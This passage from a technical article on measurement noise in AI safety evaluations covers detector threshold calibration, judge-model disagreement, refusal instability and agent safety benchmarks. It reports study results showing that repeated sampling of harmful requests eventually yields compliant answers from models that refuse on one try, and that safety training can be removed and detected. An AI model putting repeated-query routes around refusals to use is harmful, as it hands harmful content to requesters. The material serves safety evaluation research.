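If the team instead rescores the same calibration prompts on each run and recomputes the threshold, a uniform shift does no harm, because the threshold moves with the scores. Random drift still matters because it moves the threshold by about as much as it moves the eighth-highest score, and this affects every decision near the threshold.

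Drawing a new calibration set for every run adds far more variation. Two thresholds set on independent samples of 800 benign prompts classify, on average, about 0.4% of benign prompts differently. That is roughly twice as many flips as the largest BF16 shift causes and more than 40 times as many as a typical one. In the bell-curve example with 90% recall, the two thresholds would also classify about 2.6% of harmful prompts differently.

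A deployed detector should keep its threshold fixed. When the configuration changes, such as with a new GPU model or number format, the team can rescore the saved calibration prompts, recompute the threshold and record the result as a new version. Redrawing the calibration set is useful for measuring how much the threshold depends on which prompts are drawn.

### Thresholds that moved in published studies

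Few published studies test threshold stability, and one of the most detailed concerns efficiency rather than safety. *The Detection–Extraction Gap* (Wang and Zhu, 2026) examines when a reasoning model can stop early. Its method samples eight continuations from a partly finished chain of reasoning and stops if a large enough share of them agree on an answer. Wang and Zhu chose the threshold for that share from five values between 0.5 and 1, taking the lowest that kept accuracy at least as high as with full reasoning and triggered early stopping on no more than 5% of the problems the model always got wrong.

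They repeated the choice of threshold on 100 random half-and-half splits of each of two benchmarks. For the larger Qwen3 model in thinking mode, 94 of the 100 splits of the 500-problem MATH-500 gave the same threshold. For the two Qwen3 models without thinking, the most common threshold came up in only 63 and 44 splits. On GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 problems, the most common threshold came up in between 37 and 75 splits, depending on the model.

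The 5% limit explains part of this. Without thinking, the larger model always failed on 43 problems, so each half had about 21, and a single false trigger nearly reached the limit. Three of the 43 could trigger at a threshold of 0.75, so whether a split allowed that threshold depended largely on how many of those three fell in the calibration half.

Wang and Zhu had also calibrated on a single split of each benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, the threshold from that split differed from the most common threshold across 100 random splits for all five models. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.625, whereas 75 of the random splits gave 1. Accuracy varied little between splits, with a standard deviation of at most 3 points, but the share of reasoning saved had a standard deviation of 11.3 points for one model.

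Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, calibrated a safety threshold on a much smaller sample. His tool checks whether someone has removed a model's safety training. It runs 16 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts through the model and measures how far apart the model's activations are for the two groups. A model passes if the separation exceeds 3.5 standard deviations. Messenger first derived this threshold from the same 14 models he used to test the tool. To check the threshold, he left out each model in turn, recalculated the threshold from the other 13, and used it to classify the model he had left out.

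The passing threshold ranged from 2.97 to 4.55 depending on which model Messenger left out, and the tool classified 10 of the 14 models correctly. Two models with deliberately disabled refusals had separations of 3.33 and 4.54. Both values lie inside that range, so choosing between two equally reasonable thresholds could decide whether either model passed. The measurements were also uncertain. When Messenger resampled the 16 pairs 1,000 times for each model and each of three safety concepts, the 95% interval included 3.5 in 26 of 42 cases.

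### Guarantees and what they cost

Conformal prediction methods set thresholds without assuming a shape for the distribution of scores. For a false positive rate of at most α, the split version sets the threshold at the k-th highest of n calibration scores, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 800 benign prompts and α at 1%, k is 8, so the threshold is the eighth-highest score, the same one the team already has.

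The guarantee limits the false positive rate to at most 1% on average over calibration sets. As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out, this controls only the mean of the Beta distribution, not how often an unlucky calibration sample occurs. The team has only one calibration set, and the chance that it gives a false positive rate above 1% is still about 45%. The guarantee also averages over inputs, as *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains. If 90% of benign prompts were in English, a detector could flag 0.5% of those and 5.5% of the benign prompts in other languages and still meet the 1% target.

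The team can choose a smaller k to get a guarantee for its particular calibration set. The chance that the true rate exceeds α equals the chance that a binomial count with n trials and probability α is at most k − 1. For n = 800 and α = 1%, this chance is 4.2% at k = 4 and 9.8% at k = 5, so a team that wants 95% confidence would therefore use the fourth-highest score. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) applies the same idea to find how many calibration examples a chosen confidence requires, using the inverse of the Beta distribution.

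The table shows how much this caution lowers recall in the bell-curve example, where recall is 90% at a false positive rate of exactly 1%.

| Benign calibration prompts | k for 1% on average | k for 1% with 95% confidence | Average false positive rate with the stricter k | Recall at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | none | – | – |
| 800 | 8 | 4 | 0.50% | 85% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 13 | 0.65% | 87% |
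| 10,000 | 100 | 84 | 0.84% | 89% |

With 200 benign calibration prompts, even a threshold at the highest benign score leaves a 13% chance that the true rate exceeds 1% (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Reaching 95% confidence requires at least 299 benign prompts.

The exact Beta or binomial calculation matters at such low rates, because general-purpose bounds are too loose. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) quotes a standard bound under which the true rate is at most α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability 1 − δ. For the running example with 95% confidence, the bound adds 4.3 percentage points to α, so it guarantees only that the rate is below 5.3%. The same limit calculated from the Beta distribution is about 1.6%.

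A larger calibration set reduces the conflict between caution and recall. If the team moves 800 benign prompts from training to calibration, k rises to 16 and the standard deviation falls to 0.25 points, but the detector has a third fewer benign examples to learn from. Logs from a deployed system are an easier source of calibration prompts, since nearly all messages are benign. If one in a thousand is an attack, 10,000 logged messages contain about ten. Even if all ten scored above the threshold, they would be only ten of the 100 messages there, so the true false positive rate would be about 0.9% rather than 1%. The threshold would be slightly too strict, and recall slightly lower.

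Learn then Test, a method published by Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2025, handles risks that have no simple Beta formula. Messoudi and Mansar used it to limit the false omission rate, the share of allowed inputs that are harmful. The developer fixes the candidate thresholds and their order before looking at the calibration data. For each candidate, a binomial test gives the probability of seeing so few harmful inputs if the true rate were at the limit. The procedure stops at the first candidate that fails and returns the most permissive one that passed.

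Suppose the limit on the share of allowed prompts that are harmful is 5%, the accepted chance of error is 10%, and a candidate threshold allows 200 calibration prompts. If six of these are harmful, the observed rate is 3%. But if the true rate were 5%, there would still be a 12% chance of seeing six or fewer harmful prompts. That is above the accepted 10%, so the candidate fails. With five harmful prompts, the chance is 6% and the candidate passes.

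Messoudi and Mansar compared three ways of choosing a threshold, using 47 model-dataset pairs and six risk limits. Two of their six datasets covered document search, and the other four covered moderation and safety.

| Method | Test results above the limit | Largest excess, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the score as a true probability | 105 of 250 (42.0%) | 73.3 |
| Pick the best threshold within the limit on the calibration set | 108 of 209 (51.7%) | 8.6 |
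| Learn then Test | 12 of 153 (7.8%) | 3.5 |

Choosing a threshold whose observed calibration risk is just inside the limit should produce a figure like 51.7%, because the true risk is then about as likely to be above the limit as below it. The running example's 45% has the same cause. A test result above the limit does not prove that the true risk exceeded it, because the test sets were samples too.

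Learn then Test did better partly because it often returned no threshold. With a limit of 5%, it returned one in only 10 of the 47 combinations. In the other 37, the system would have to block every input. At that limit, the test also needs at least 45 allowed calibration examples, even if none of them is harmful.

The false omission rate depends on how common attacks are, and about half of the examples in these datasets were positive. If only one message in a thousand is an attack, a system that allows everything has a false omission rate of 0.1%, so a 5% limit on that rate would give no protection. All of these guarantees depend on future inputs resembling the calibration data, and harmful inputs may stop resembling it when attackers change their methods.

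Wang and Zhu recommend choosing the threshold on 100 random splits and using the most common result. This protects against an odd split, but repeated splitting can't protect against an unusual pool. Bootstrapping, which draws new samples from the data with replacement, has the same limit. It can show a team how much its threshold might vary, but it can't produce a benign score higher than those already in the data, so it works poorly when only one or two prompts lie above the threshold. For safety-critical uses, Wang and Zhu suggest requiring all eight continuations to agree.

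### Choosing and testing on the same data

If the team measured the false positive rate on the same 800 prompts it used to set the threshold, it would get exactly 1% every time, however bad the threshold was. The same problem can affect a claim such as "90% recall at a 1% false positive rate". If the developer chose the threshold that gave 1% on the test set, the reported rate is 1% by construction, and a threshold chosen in advance might have given 0.5% or 1.7%.

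Choosing the best of several options on the test data makes the result look too good, as does picking the best of many seeds. In Messenger's study, the tool uses the same 16 pairs to pick the network layer with the largest separation, compute the direction between the two groups, and measure the separation. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it reported a separation of 8.37, which is above the 95% interval from resampling (3.64 to 7.95). Messenger recommends reporting the lower end of the interval instead. By that standard, four of the six ordinary instruction-tuned models that had passed would fall below 3.5.

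In *Should This Case Be Adapted?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied software that outlines organs in medical scans and adjusts itself to each new scan for a fixed number of steps. They measured the share of the adjusted area that became less accurate. When they chose the number of steps on separate calibration scans, this share was 16.4% on heart scans and 24.2% on prostate scans. Had they chosen the number that looked best on the evaluation scans, they could have reported 12.9% and 17.1%. When they resampled both sets of scans, the two choices agreed only 0.3% of the time for the heart and 7.1% for the prostate. Random picks among four options would agree 25% of the time, so the calibration and evaluation scans probably differed systematically, and more calibration scans from the same source would not have solved the problem.

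A separate benign test set avoids these errors and measures the threshold that the team will use. If the frozen detector flags eight of 800 new benign prompts, the exact 95% interval for its true false positive rate is 0.4% to 2.0%. *MEMSAD* (2026), which describes a detector for malicious entries in an AI agent's memory, takes this approach. With 200 calibration samples, its general formula for the combined calibration and test error gives a value above 1, which is uninformative as a probability. The paper instead reports the exact interval from 1,000 benign test samples with no false alarms, which is 0 to 0.4%.

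## How sampled answers and judge models change a safety score

A refusal or attack-success rate can change between runs even when the prompts stay the same, because the tested model can answer a prompt differently each time and the judge model can label the same answer differently.

### One probability per prompt

Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer to a prompt with probability p. One run produces only one label, safe or unsafe, so it gives little information about p. Two runs produce different labels with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is 0.5 but only about 2% when p is 0.01. A prompt's label is therefore most likely to change between runs when p is near 0.5.

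For a fixed set of N prompts, the standard deviation of the overall rate between runs is √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))/N, where pᵢ is the probability for prompt i. In the earlier example, the judge labelled 80 of 400 answers as compliance, a rate of 20%. Three very different models could have this same average rate.

| Probability of compliance | Standard deviation between runs, in points | Average number of labels that differ between two runs |
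|---|---|---|
| 100% on 80 prompts, 0% on 320 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% on 60, 50% on 40, 0% on 300 | 0.8 | 20 |
| 20% on all 400 | 2.0 | 128 |

In the middle row, 20 labels change but the overall rate moves by only about a point, because most of the flips cancel out. A steady average is therefore weak evidence that a model behaves consistently. *PASTABench* (2026), which tests how well models monitor records of AI agents and interrupt unsafe ones, ran seven open-weight models eight times on 1,139 records at a temperature of 0.7. Most standard deviations were below one percentage point, and the largest was 1.22. But even if a model decided every record by coin toss, its overall rate would have a standard deviation of only 1.5 points.

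### Larsen's study of refusals

Larsen (2026) looked at individual prompts in *The Instability of Safety*, first posted in December 2025 and revised in October 2026. After removing near-duplicates, he had 876 harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, another public collection. Four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each request at four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0) with five seeds per temperature, which gave 20 answers per prompt from each model and 70,080 in total. A judge model labelled every answer as refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

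Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of a prompt's answers that have its most common label:

SSI = (count of the most common label)/(number of answers).

The index measures how consistent the answers to a prompt are, not whether they are safe. One request for copyrighted text got 11 partial answers, 7 compliant ones and 2 refusals, so its index was 11/20 = 0.55. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8.

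| Model | Average index | Flip rate, all 20 answers | Flip rate, temperature 0 | Flip rate, temperature 1.0 | Unstable prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.965 | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.944 | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% | 11.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.938 | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% | 12.0% |

The flip rates of 18% to 28% cover all four temperatures, so they partly reflect a deliberate change of setting. They also come from 20 answers per prompt, whereas the figures for a single temperature come from five. More answers give more chances to see a rare label. If each answer to a prompt has a 5% chance of getting the less common label, the prompt will flip in 23% of sets of five answers and 64% of sets of 20. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of answers per prompt are therefore not comparable.

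At temperature 0 the seed has no effect, but rounding and changes in batching can still alter the text. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer all five times for 73.4% of the prompts, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Most of these differences in wording did not change the label.

Some flips are only between refusal and partial compliance. The average flip rate across the four models was 24.9% with three labels. It fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, and to 11.4% when he counted them as refusals.

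A few kinds of request cause much of the instability. Larsen sorted the prompts into categories by keyword and found that 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. An evaluator who does not count reproducing song lyrics as a safety failure would get much steadier results from the same models.

Larsen also found that prompts with higher compliance rates were less stable. This is partly automatic, because when a model refuses almost every prompt, any prompt it sometimes answers must have a lower stability index.

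The single-author study did not cover larger models, disguised requests or jailbreaks, and automated judges assigned all the reported labels. Suzuki saw labels change in much larger hosted models, but those labels were for documents rather than refusals.

### How many answers per prompt

Larsen also estimated how many answers an evaluator needs to find a prompt's usual label. For Llama 3.1 8B, he drew some of the stored answers at random and checked whether their majority label matched the full set's majority label. The table shows how often the two labels matched.

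| Answers drawn | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All temperatures together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| 5 | full set | full set | full set | full set | 96.3% |
| 10 | – | – | – | – | 97.8% |

He recommends one answer per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more than three at higher ones, and ten if the evaluator mixes temperatures.

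These figures are probably optimistic, because the sampled answers are compared with a majority label that they helped determine. If a prompt's answers are equally likely to get either of two labels, one answer picked from five will match the majority of those five 69% of the time, but it will match the majority of five new answers only half the time. The study also doesn't show that five answers are enough at temperature 1.0, because the full set contained only five.

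Majority voting also hides less common behaviour. If a prompt produces an unsafe answer 20% of the time, a majority vote over five answers will label it safe 94% of the time. An evaluator who wants the average unsafe rate should average all the labels instead.

### Noise and bias in the judge

Larsen used two judge models on the same stored answers from Llama 3.1 8B, so any difference in the results came from the judges alone. The flip rate was 32% with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and 27.3% with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

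On about 35,000 answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the two judges agreed 89.1% of the time. Most answers were refusals, so two judges assigning labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed 71.2% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (89.1 − 71.2)/(100 − 71.2) = 0.62. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also warns that raw agreement can be high because one label is very common.

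The judges also differed systematically. Llama labelled 5.6% of the answers as compliance and Claude 8.3%, so replacing Llama with Claude as the judge would raise the reported compliance rate by almost half, even if the tested models stayed the same.

A judge model can also give different labels to the same answer. An evaluator can measure this by storing an answer and having the judge label it several times. Larsen's data allow a similar test because, for some prompts, all five answers at temperature 0 were identical. Claude, the judge, ran at its default temperature of 1.0 and gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 such sets from Llama 3.1 8B and 9 of 154 from Qwen 2.5 7B. At least nine of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge alone. If the same rate applied to all 876 prompts, the judge would cause about 51 flips, though answers that vary in wording may be easier or harder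 to label.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. About 30% of the questions got the same verdict every time, but for 28%, more than a fifth of the verdicts went against the majority. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the disagreement but did not remove it. The models were judging general quality, and Yagubyan chose pairs that were close, so a judge should be more consistent when judging a clear refusal.

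Having the judge score the same stored answer several times and taking the majority verdict reduces this kind of noise. If each vote is right 90% of the time and the votes are independent, a majority of three is right 97.2% of the time and a majority of five 99.1%. Yagubyan's close comparisons needed 11 votes on average for the majority to match the 50-vote verdict with 95% probability.

Adding votes makes a judge's label more consistent, but it does not correct a bias that all the votes share. If a judge mislabels a certain kind of answer 70% of the time, a majority of three votes is wrong 78% of the time, and a majority of 11 is wrong 92% of the time.

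A judge that always gives the same answers the same scores can still be badly wrong. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested keyword matching, a deterministic method that counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a list of refusal phrases. It gave a success rate of 96.0% for harmful requests translated into less common languages, while a Qwen3 model with a detailed scoring guide gave 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

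If the true unsafe rate is α, the judge's recall is r and its false positive rate is f, the average reported rate is

rα + f(1 − α).

If 5% of a model's answers are unsafe, a judge that catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones will report an average unsafe rate of 6.4%. The judge's error rates can also differ between the models under test. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two systems each give unsafe answers half the time, and the judge is right on 80% of the answers from each. The reported rates average 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because the judge more often misses unsafe answers from the first and more often raises false alarms on the second. Detecting this problem requires comparing the judge's labels with careful human labels separately for each tested model.

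### Average rates and at-least-once rates

A developer may want to know how often a typical answer is unsafe, or whether someone who keeps asking will eventually get an unsafe one. If each try is independent and has the same probability p, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each answer to a prompt has a probability p = 0.02 of being unsafe, the chance that all k = 50 independently sampled answers are safe is 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.364, so the chance of at least one unsafe answer is 63.6%. A test with one answer per prompt would show a safe answer 98% of the time.

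Suppose a test has 400 prompts. The model never answers 340 of them unsafely, answers 40 unsafely 2% of the time, and answers the other 20 unsafely 60% of the time.

| Question | Expected result |
|---|---|
| How often is a single answer unsafe? | 3.2% of answers |
| How many prompts usually get an unsafe answer? | 5% of prompts |
| How many get at least one unsafe answer in 5 tries? | 5.9% of prompts |
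| How many get at least one in 50 tries? | 11.4% of prompts |
| How many can ever get one? | 15% of prompts |

All five figures describe the same model. No finite test can establish the last one, because a prompt with a very small p may give only safe answers in the test.

An evaluator has to apply the formula to each prompt and then average the results, because the average rate alone does not determine the other rates. Putting the average of 3.2% into the formula with k = 50 gives 80%, far above the correct 11.4%, because most of the prompts have no risk.

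Each prompt's p is also unknown. With m stored answers, c of them unsafe, the evaluator can calculate the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one unsafe answer:

1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If two of ten answers are unsafe and k is 5, this is 1 − 56/252 = 78%. The estimate is right on average for independent answers, whereas putting the observed 20% into the earlier formula gives 67% and tends to be too low. The method works only if k is no larger than m.

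Chouldechova and colleagues gave 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 models under 49 sampling settings and collected 49 answers per prompt for each setting. The average success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the at-least-once rate, the share of prompts with at least one success, rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, success became less likely on many prompts, but on others it went from almost impossible to slightly possible, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

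Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B each of 50 harmful requests 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, without a jailbreak. In their main test, which used one answer per request, the success rate had been 0% according to all three judges. After 100 tries, the share of requests with at least one success was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by a trained classifier and 50% by the Qwen3 judge. One of the researchers, reading informally, put the share at about 42%.

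Judge errors accumulate over tries in the same way. As Nguyen and colleagues calculate, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, independently each time, will flag at least one of 50 safe answers 39.5% of the time. An evaluator who reports at-least-once rates should therefore recheck flagged answers, preferably by hand, before counting them.

Larsen found at least one compliant answer in 454 of his 3,504 combinations of prompt and model. For these, the median expected number of queries to get a compliant answer was two. This median leaves out rarer failures, since a prompt with a 2% chance of compliance would produce no compliant answers in 20 tries 67% of the time.

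### Agents and long tasks

An AI agent takes many steps to finish a task, and any of them can be unsafe. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on simulated tasks that averaged 14.7 turns, and some unsafe outcomes appeared only after several safe steps. If an agent has a 1% chance of an unsafe action at each of 15 independent steps, 14% of its runs will contain at least one. Two runs will then get different safety labels 24% of the time, compared with 2% if the task took a single step.

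Real steps also depend on one another. An agent that opens a different file first will read different text and choose different tools, and may end up with another plan. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) recorded 60,000 runs by coding agents on 500 software problems. Runs on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Over ten runs of the same configuration, the gap between the best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores steadier.

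These tests measured ability rather than safety, but the same statistics apply to safety scores. An agent built on the DeepSWE-preview model solved 34.4% of the problems on an average run, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) quotes an estimate by Bjarnason and colleagues that it takes about nine runs to detect a two-point improvement and about 36 to detect a one-point improvement.

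*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' safety on 110 ordinary office tasks, each with a hidden risk. One task was to schedule a meeting about an employee's resignation without revealing the resignation in a shared calendar. Each agent attempted each task five times.

| Model | Safe on all five attempts | Safe on at least one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.7% | not listed here |
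| Claude Fable 5.1 | 37.3% | not listed here |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23.6% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 51.8% |

Gemini ranks above DeepSeek on the first measure and below it on the second. DeepSeek's attempts had mixed results on 42.7% of the tasks, and Gemini's on 22.8%. A single run of each could easily have missed this difference in consistency.

The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 90% of 300 runs. The reviewers could see its verdicts, which may have raised the agreement. Requiring all five attempts at a task to be labelled safe makes the score very sensitive to false alarms. If a judge had an independent 6% chance of wrongly flagging each safe attempt, an agent that was always safe would pass all five attempts on about 73% of the tasks, which is close to GPT-6 Astra's score. Judge errors probably cluster on particular tasks, which would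 reduce the effect.

Some agent tests look steadier across repeated runs. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) has 155 test cases in 30 categories. In a study that repeated agent runs three times, 27 categories varied by at most one successful attack across runs, and 16 of those did not vary at all. But categories average only about five cases, so one case can change a category's attack success rate by about 20 percentage points. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends reporting the worst result and the frequency of serious failures alongside the average.

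### Rewording is a change of input

A model may also give different answers when someone rephrases the prompt. This is sensitivity to the input, not non-determinism, and it would remain even if rerunning the same prompt always gave the same answer.

Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, measured how much rewording a prompt changes a safety score, without sampling any answers. They asked seven vision-language models to classify material as safe or unsafe, and calculated the probability of "unsafe" from the logits for the first token. Across fifteen versions of the instructions with the same meaning, the standard deviation of this probability averaged 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. Repeated runs of a single version would not reveal this variation.

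A judge model's verdict can also change with the wording of its instructions. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases tested. An evaluator can separate this effect from run-to-run variation by running each version several times and comparing the differences between versions with the differences between reruns of the same version.

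## Measuring how much each source contributes

If a detector's recall falls from 90% to 87% between two runs, the embeddings, the split, the training or the threshold could have caused the drop. A team can find out which by saving the output of every stage, rerunning parts of the pipeline and comparing the results.

### Finding where two runs first differ

The easiest test is to run the unchanged pipeline twice and compare the saved outputs stage by stage, in order. Comparing hashes is enough to detect a difference. If a stage received identical input in both runs but produced different output, the variation arose in that stage.

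| First saved output that differs | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Cleaned prompts | duplicate removal, file order |
| Embeddings | batching, GPU model, number format, model version |
| List of prompts in each set | split seed, row order, software version |
| Classifier weights | training seed, order of examples, atomic adds |
| Model's answers | sampling, batching, changes by the provider |
| Judge's labels | the judge's own sampling or batching |

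A difference in one stage usually carries through to the later stages and hides any variation they add. To check for that variation, the team can give both runs the same saved output from the stage that differed, then compare the later stages again.

Two consecutive runs on a lightly loaded server may match even if the pipeline is unstable under heavier load. Between runs, Suzuki therefore killed and restarted the pipeline, varied the number of documents processed at once (1, 4 or 16), and added and then deleted a document. None of these changes should affect the result.

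The first stage whose output differs does not always change the most labels. When Suzuki moved his pipeline to a new GPU model, the hashes first differed at the step that reads text from scanned pages. But 30 of the 34 changed labels belonged to assessments whose prompts were still identical, so most of the changes arose in the language model, several stages later.

### Repeating one stage at a time

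To measure how much a stage contributes, the team repeats that stage many times while keeping everything before it fixed. Each repetition is called a replicate.

| Source | Reuse | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model | prompts and answers | labels |
| Sampling of answers | prompts, judge and its instructions | answers and their labels |
| Embedding arithmetic | prompts, classifier, threshold | embeddings and scores |
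| Training seed | embeddings and split | training and choice of threshold |
| Calibration sample | classifier and test set | choice of calibration prompts and threshold |

Suzuki used this approach to test his batch-invariant kernels, turning them off in one stage at a time. With the kernels off in the text-reading stage and 16 documents in progress at once, the extracted text changed for 13 of 42 scanned documents and for none of the 294 documents that already contained digital text.

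The judge must label each new set of answers, so repeating the sampling stage also includes the judge's variation. The variances of independent sources add, so the team can subtract the judge's variance from the total. Suppose an unsafe rate has a standard deviation of 0.87 percentage points when the model generates new answers each time, and 0.35 points when the judge relabels stored answers. The standard deviation from sampling alone is then √(0.87² − 0.35²) = 0.80 points.

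### Crossed and nested designs

Repeating one stage at a time can miss interactions between stages. For example, a training seed may make a large difference on one data split and none on another. The team has to vary both the seed and the split to detect this.

| Design | Split A | Split B | Split C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | seeds 1, 2, 3 | seeds 1, 2, 3 | seeds 1, 2, 3 |
| Nested | seeds 1, 2, 3 | seeds 4, 5, 6 | seeds 7, 8, 9 |

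A crossed design combines every split with every training seed, while a nested design gives each split its own seeds. Suppose a crossed design produces these recall figures, in percent:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split A | 92 | 92 | 89 | 91 |
| Split B | 89 | 86 | 86 | 87 |
| Split C | 89 | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| Average | 90 | 89 | 88 | 89 |

If the effects of the two sources added up, each result would equal its row average plus its column average minus the overall average. Split A with seed 2 would give 91 + 89 − 89 = 91, but the actual result is 92. The squared differences between the actual and expected results sum to 6 over the nine cells. Dividing this sum by (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4 gives an interaction variance of 1.5.

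The split averages (91, 87 and 89) have a variance of 4. Each is an average over three seeds, so interaction contributes 1.5/3 = 0.5 of that variance. The team subtracts this to get a variance component of 3.5 for the split. The seed averages have a variance of 1, and subtracting 0.5 for interaction leaves 0.5 for the training seed. Of the total variance of 5.5, the split accounts for 64%, the interaction for 27% and the training seed for 9%.

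If the team had varied the training seed on only one split, it would have found a variance of 3 on split A but zero on split C. A nested design would have avoided relying on a single split, but it can only measure the combined variance of the training seed and the interaction, which is 2.0 within splits. Even the crossed design can't separate the interaction from rerun noise unless the team runs each combination at least twice.

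Some sources can only be nested within others. A seed that shuffles the training examples is nested within the data split, because each split has different examples to shuffle. Answers are nested within prompts, because the third answer to one prompt doesn't correspond to the third answer to another. But a seed that sets a network's starting weights can be crossed with the split, because it produces the same weights for every split. Judge models can also be crossed with answers, because every judge can label every answer.

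The *Switchcraft* study used 20 seeds that each controlled both the data split and the starting weights. Crossing five splits with four training seeds would have taken the same number of runs and given a separate estimate for each source.

### The variance of an average

A different calculation shows how precise an unsafe rate is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population and divides the variance of the average score into two parts. With n prompts and K answers to each, the squared standard error is

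SE² = B/n + W/(nK).

B is the between-prompt variance, the variance of pᵢ across prompts, where pᵢ is the probability of an unsafe answer to prompt i. W is the within-prompt variance, the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

Suppose a test has 400 prompts and an unsafe rate of 10%, with a variance between prompts (B) of 0.06 and an average variance within prompts (W) of 0.03. If the evaluator reruns the same prompts with one answer each, only W contributes, and the rate varies with a standard deviation of √(0.03/400), or 0.87 percentage points. The full standard error also includes the variance from the choice of prompts, so it is √((0.06 + 0.03)/400), or 1.5 points.

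| Test | Answers in total | Standard deviation between reruns, in points | Full standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 prompts, 1 answer each | 400 | 0.87 | 1.50 |
| 400 prompts, 5 answers each | 2,000 | 0.39 | 1.28 |
| 400 prompts, unlimited answers | – | 0 | 1.22 |
| 2,000 prompts, 1 answer each | 2,000 | 0.39 | 0.67 |

Collecting five answers per prompt makes reruns agree much more closely but lowers the full standard error only from 1.50 to 1.28 points, so close agreement between reruns does not mean the estimate is precise. The standard deviation between reruns measures uncertainty in accuracy on these 400 prompts, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy, while the full standard error measures uncertainty in generalized accuracy.

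Miller illustrates the same point for temperature. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Under greedy decoding, the model always answers correctly if that chance is above one half and always incorrectly otherwise. W falls to zero but B rises to 1/4, so their total is unchanged. Reruns now agree perfectly, but a test with one answer per question is no more precise than before. In a second example, with chances spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, greedy decoding also raises the average score from 67% to 75%. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Where a single token gives the answer, he recommends using the token's probability as the score, which removes W without changing the model's behaviour.

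An evaluator can estimate both components from two runs. When each label is either safe or unsafe, W is half the share of prompts whose label differs between the runs. If the labels differ on 24 of 400 prompts, W is 0.06/2 = 0.03. The total variance of a single label is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so B is 0.09 − 0.03 = 0.06.

If a new prompt costs c times as much as another answer to an existing prompt, collecting K = √(cW/B) answers per prompt gives the most precision for a fixed budget. In the example, W/B is one half, so one answer per prompt is best if prompts and answers cost the same. Five are best if experts have to write and check the prompts, and each prompt costs 50 times as much as an answer.

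### Judges, days and other shared effects

The formula needs further terms if the judge varies or if something shifts a whole run at once:

SE² = B/n + G/(nK) + J/(nKM) + R/L.

Here W has two parts, G from the model's answers and J from the judge's labels. M is the number of judge labels averaged for each answer. R is the variance of effects that all prompts in a run share, such as an unannounced update to a hosted model, and L is the number of independent occasions on which the evaluator ran the test.

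In the example, G might be 0.025 and J 0.005. Collecting five judge labels per answer would lower the standard error only from 1.50 to 1.47 points. A consistent bias in the judge does not appear in the formula, because it is the same in every run.

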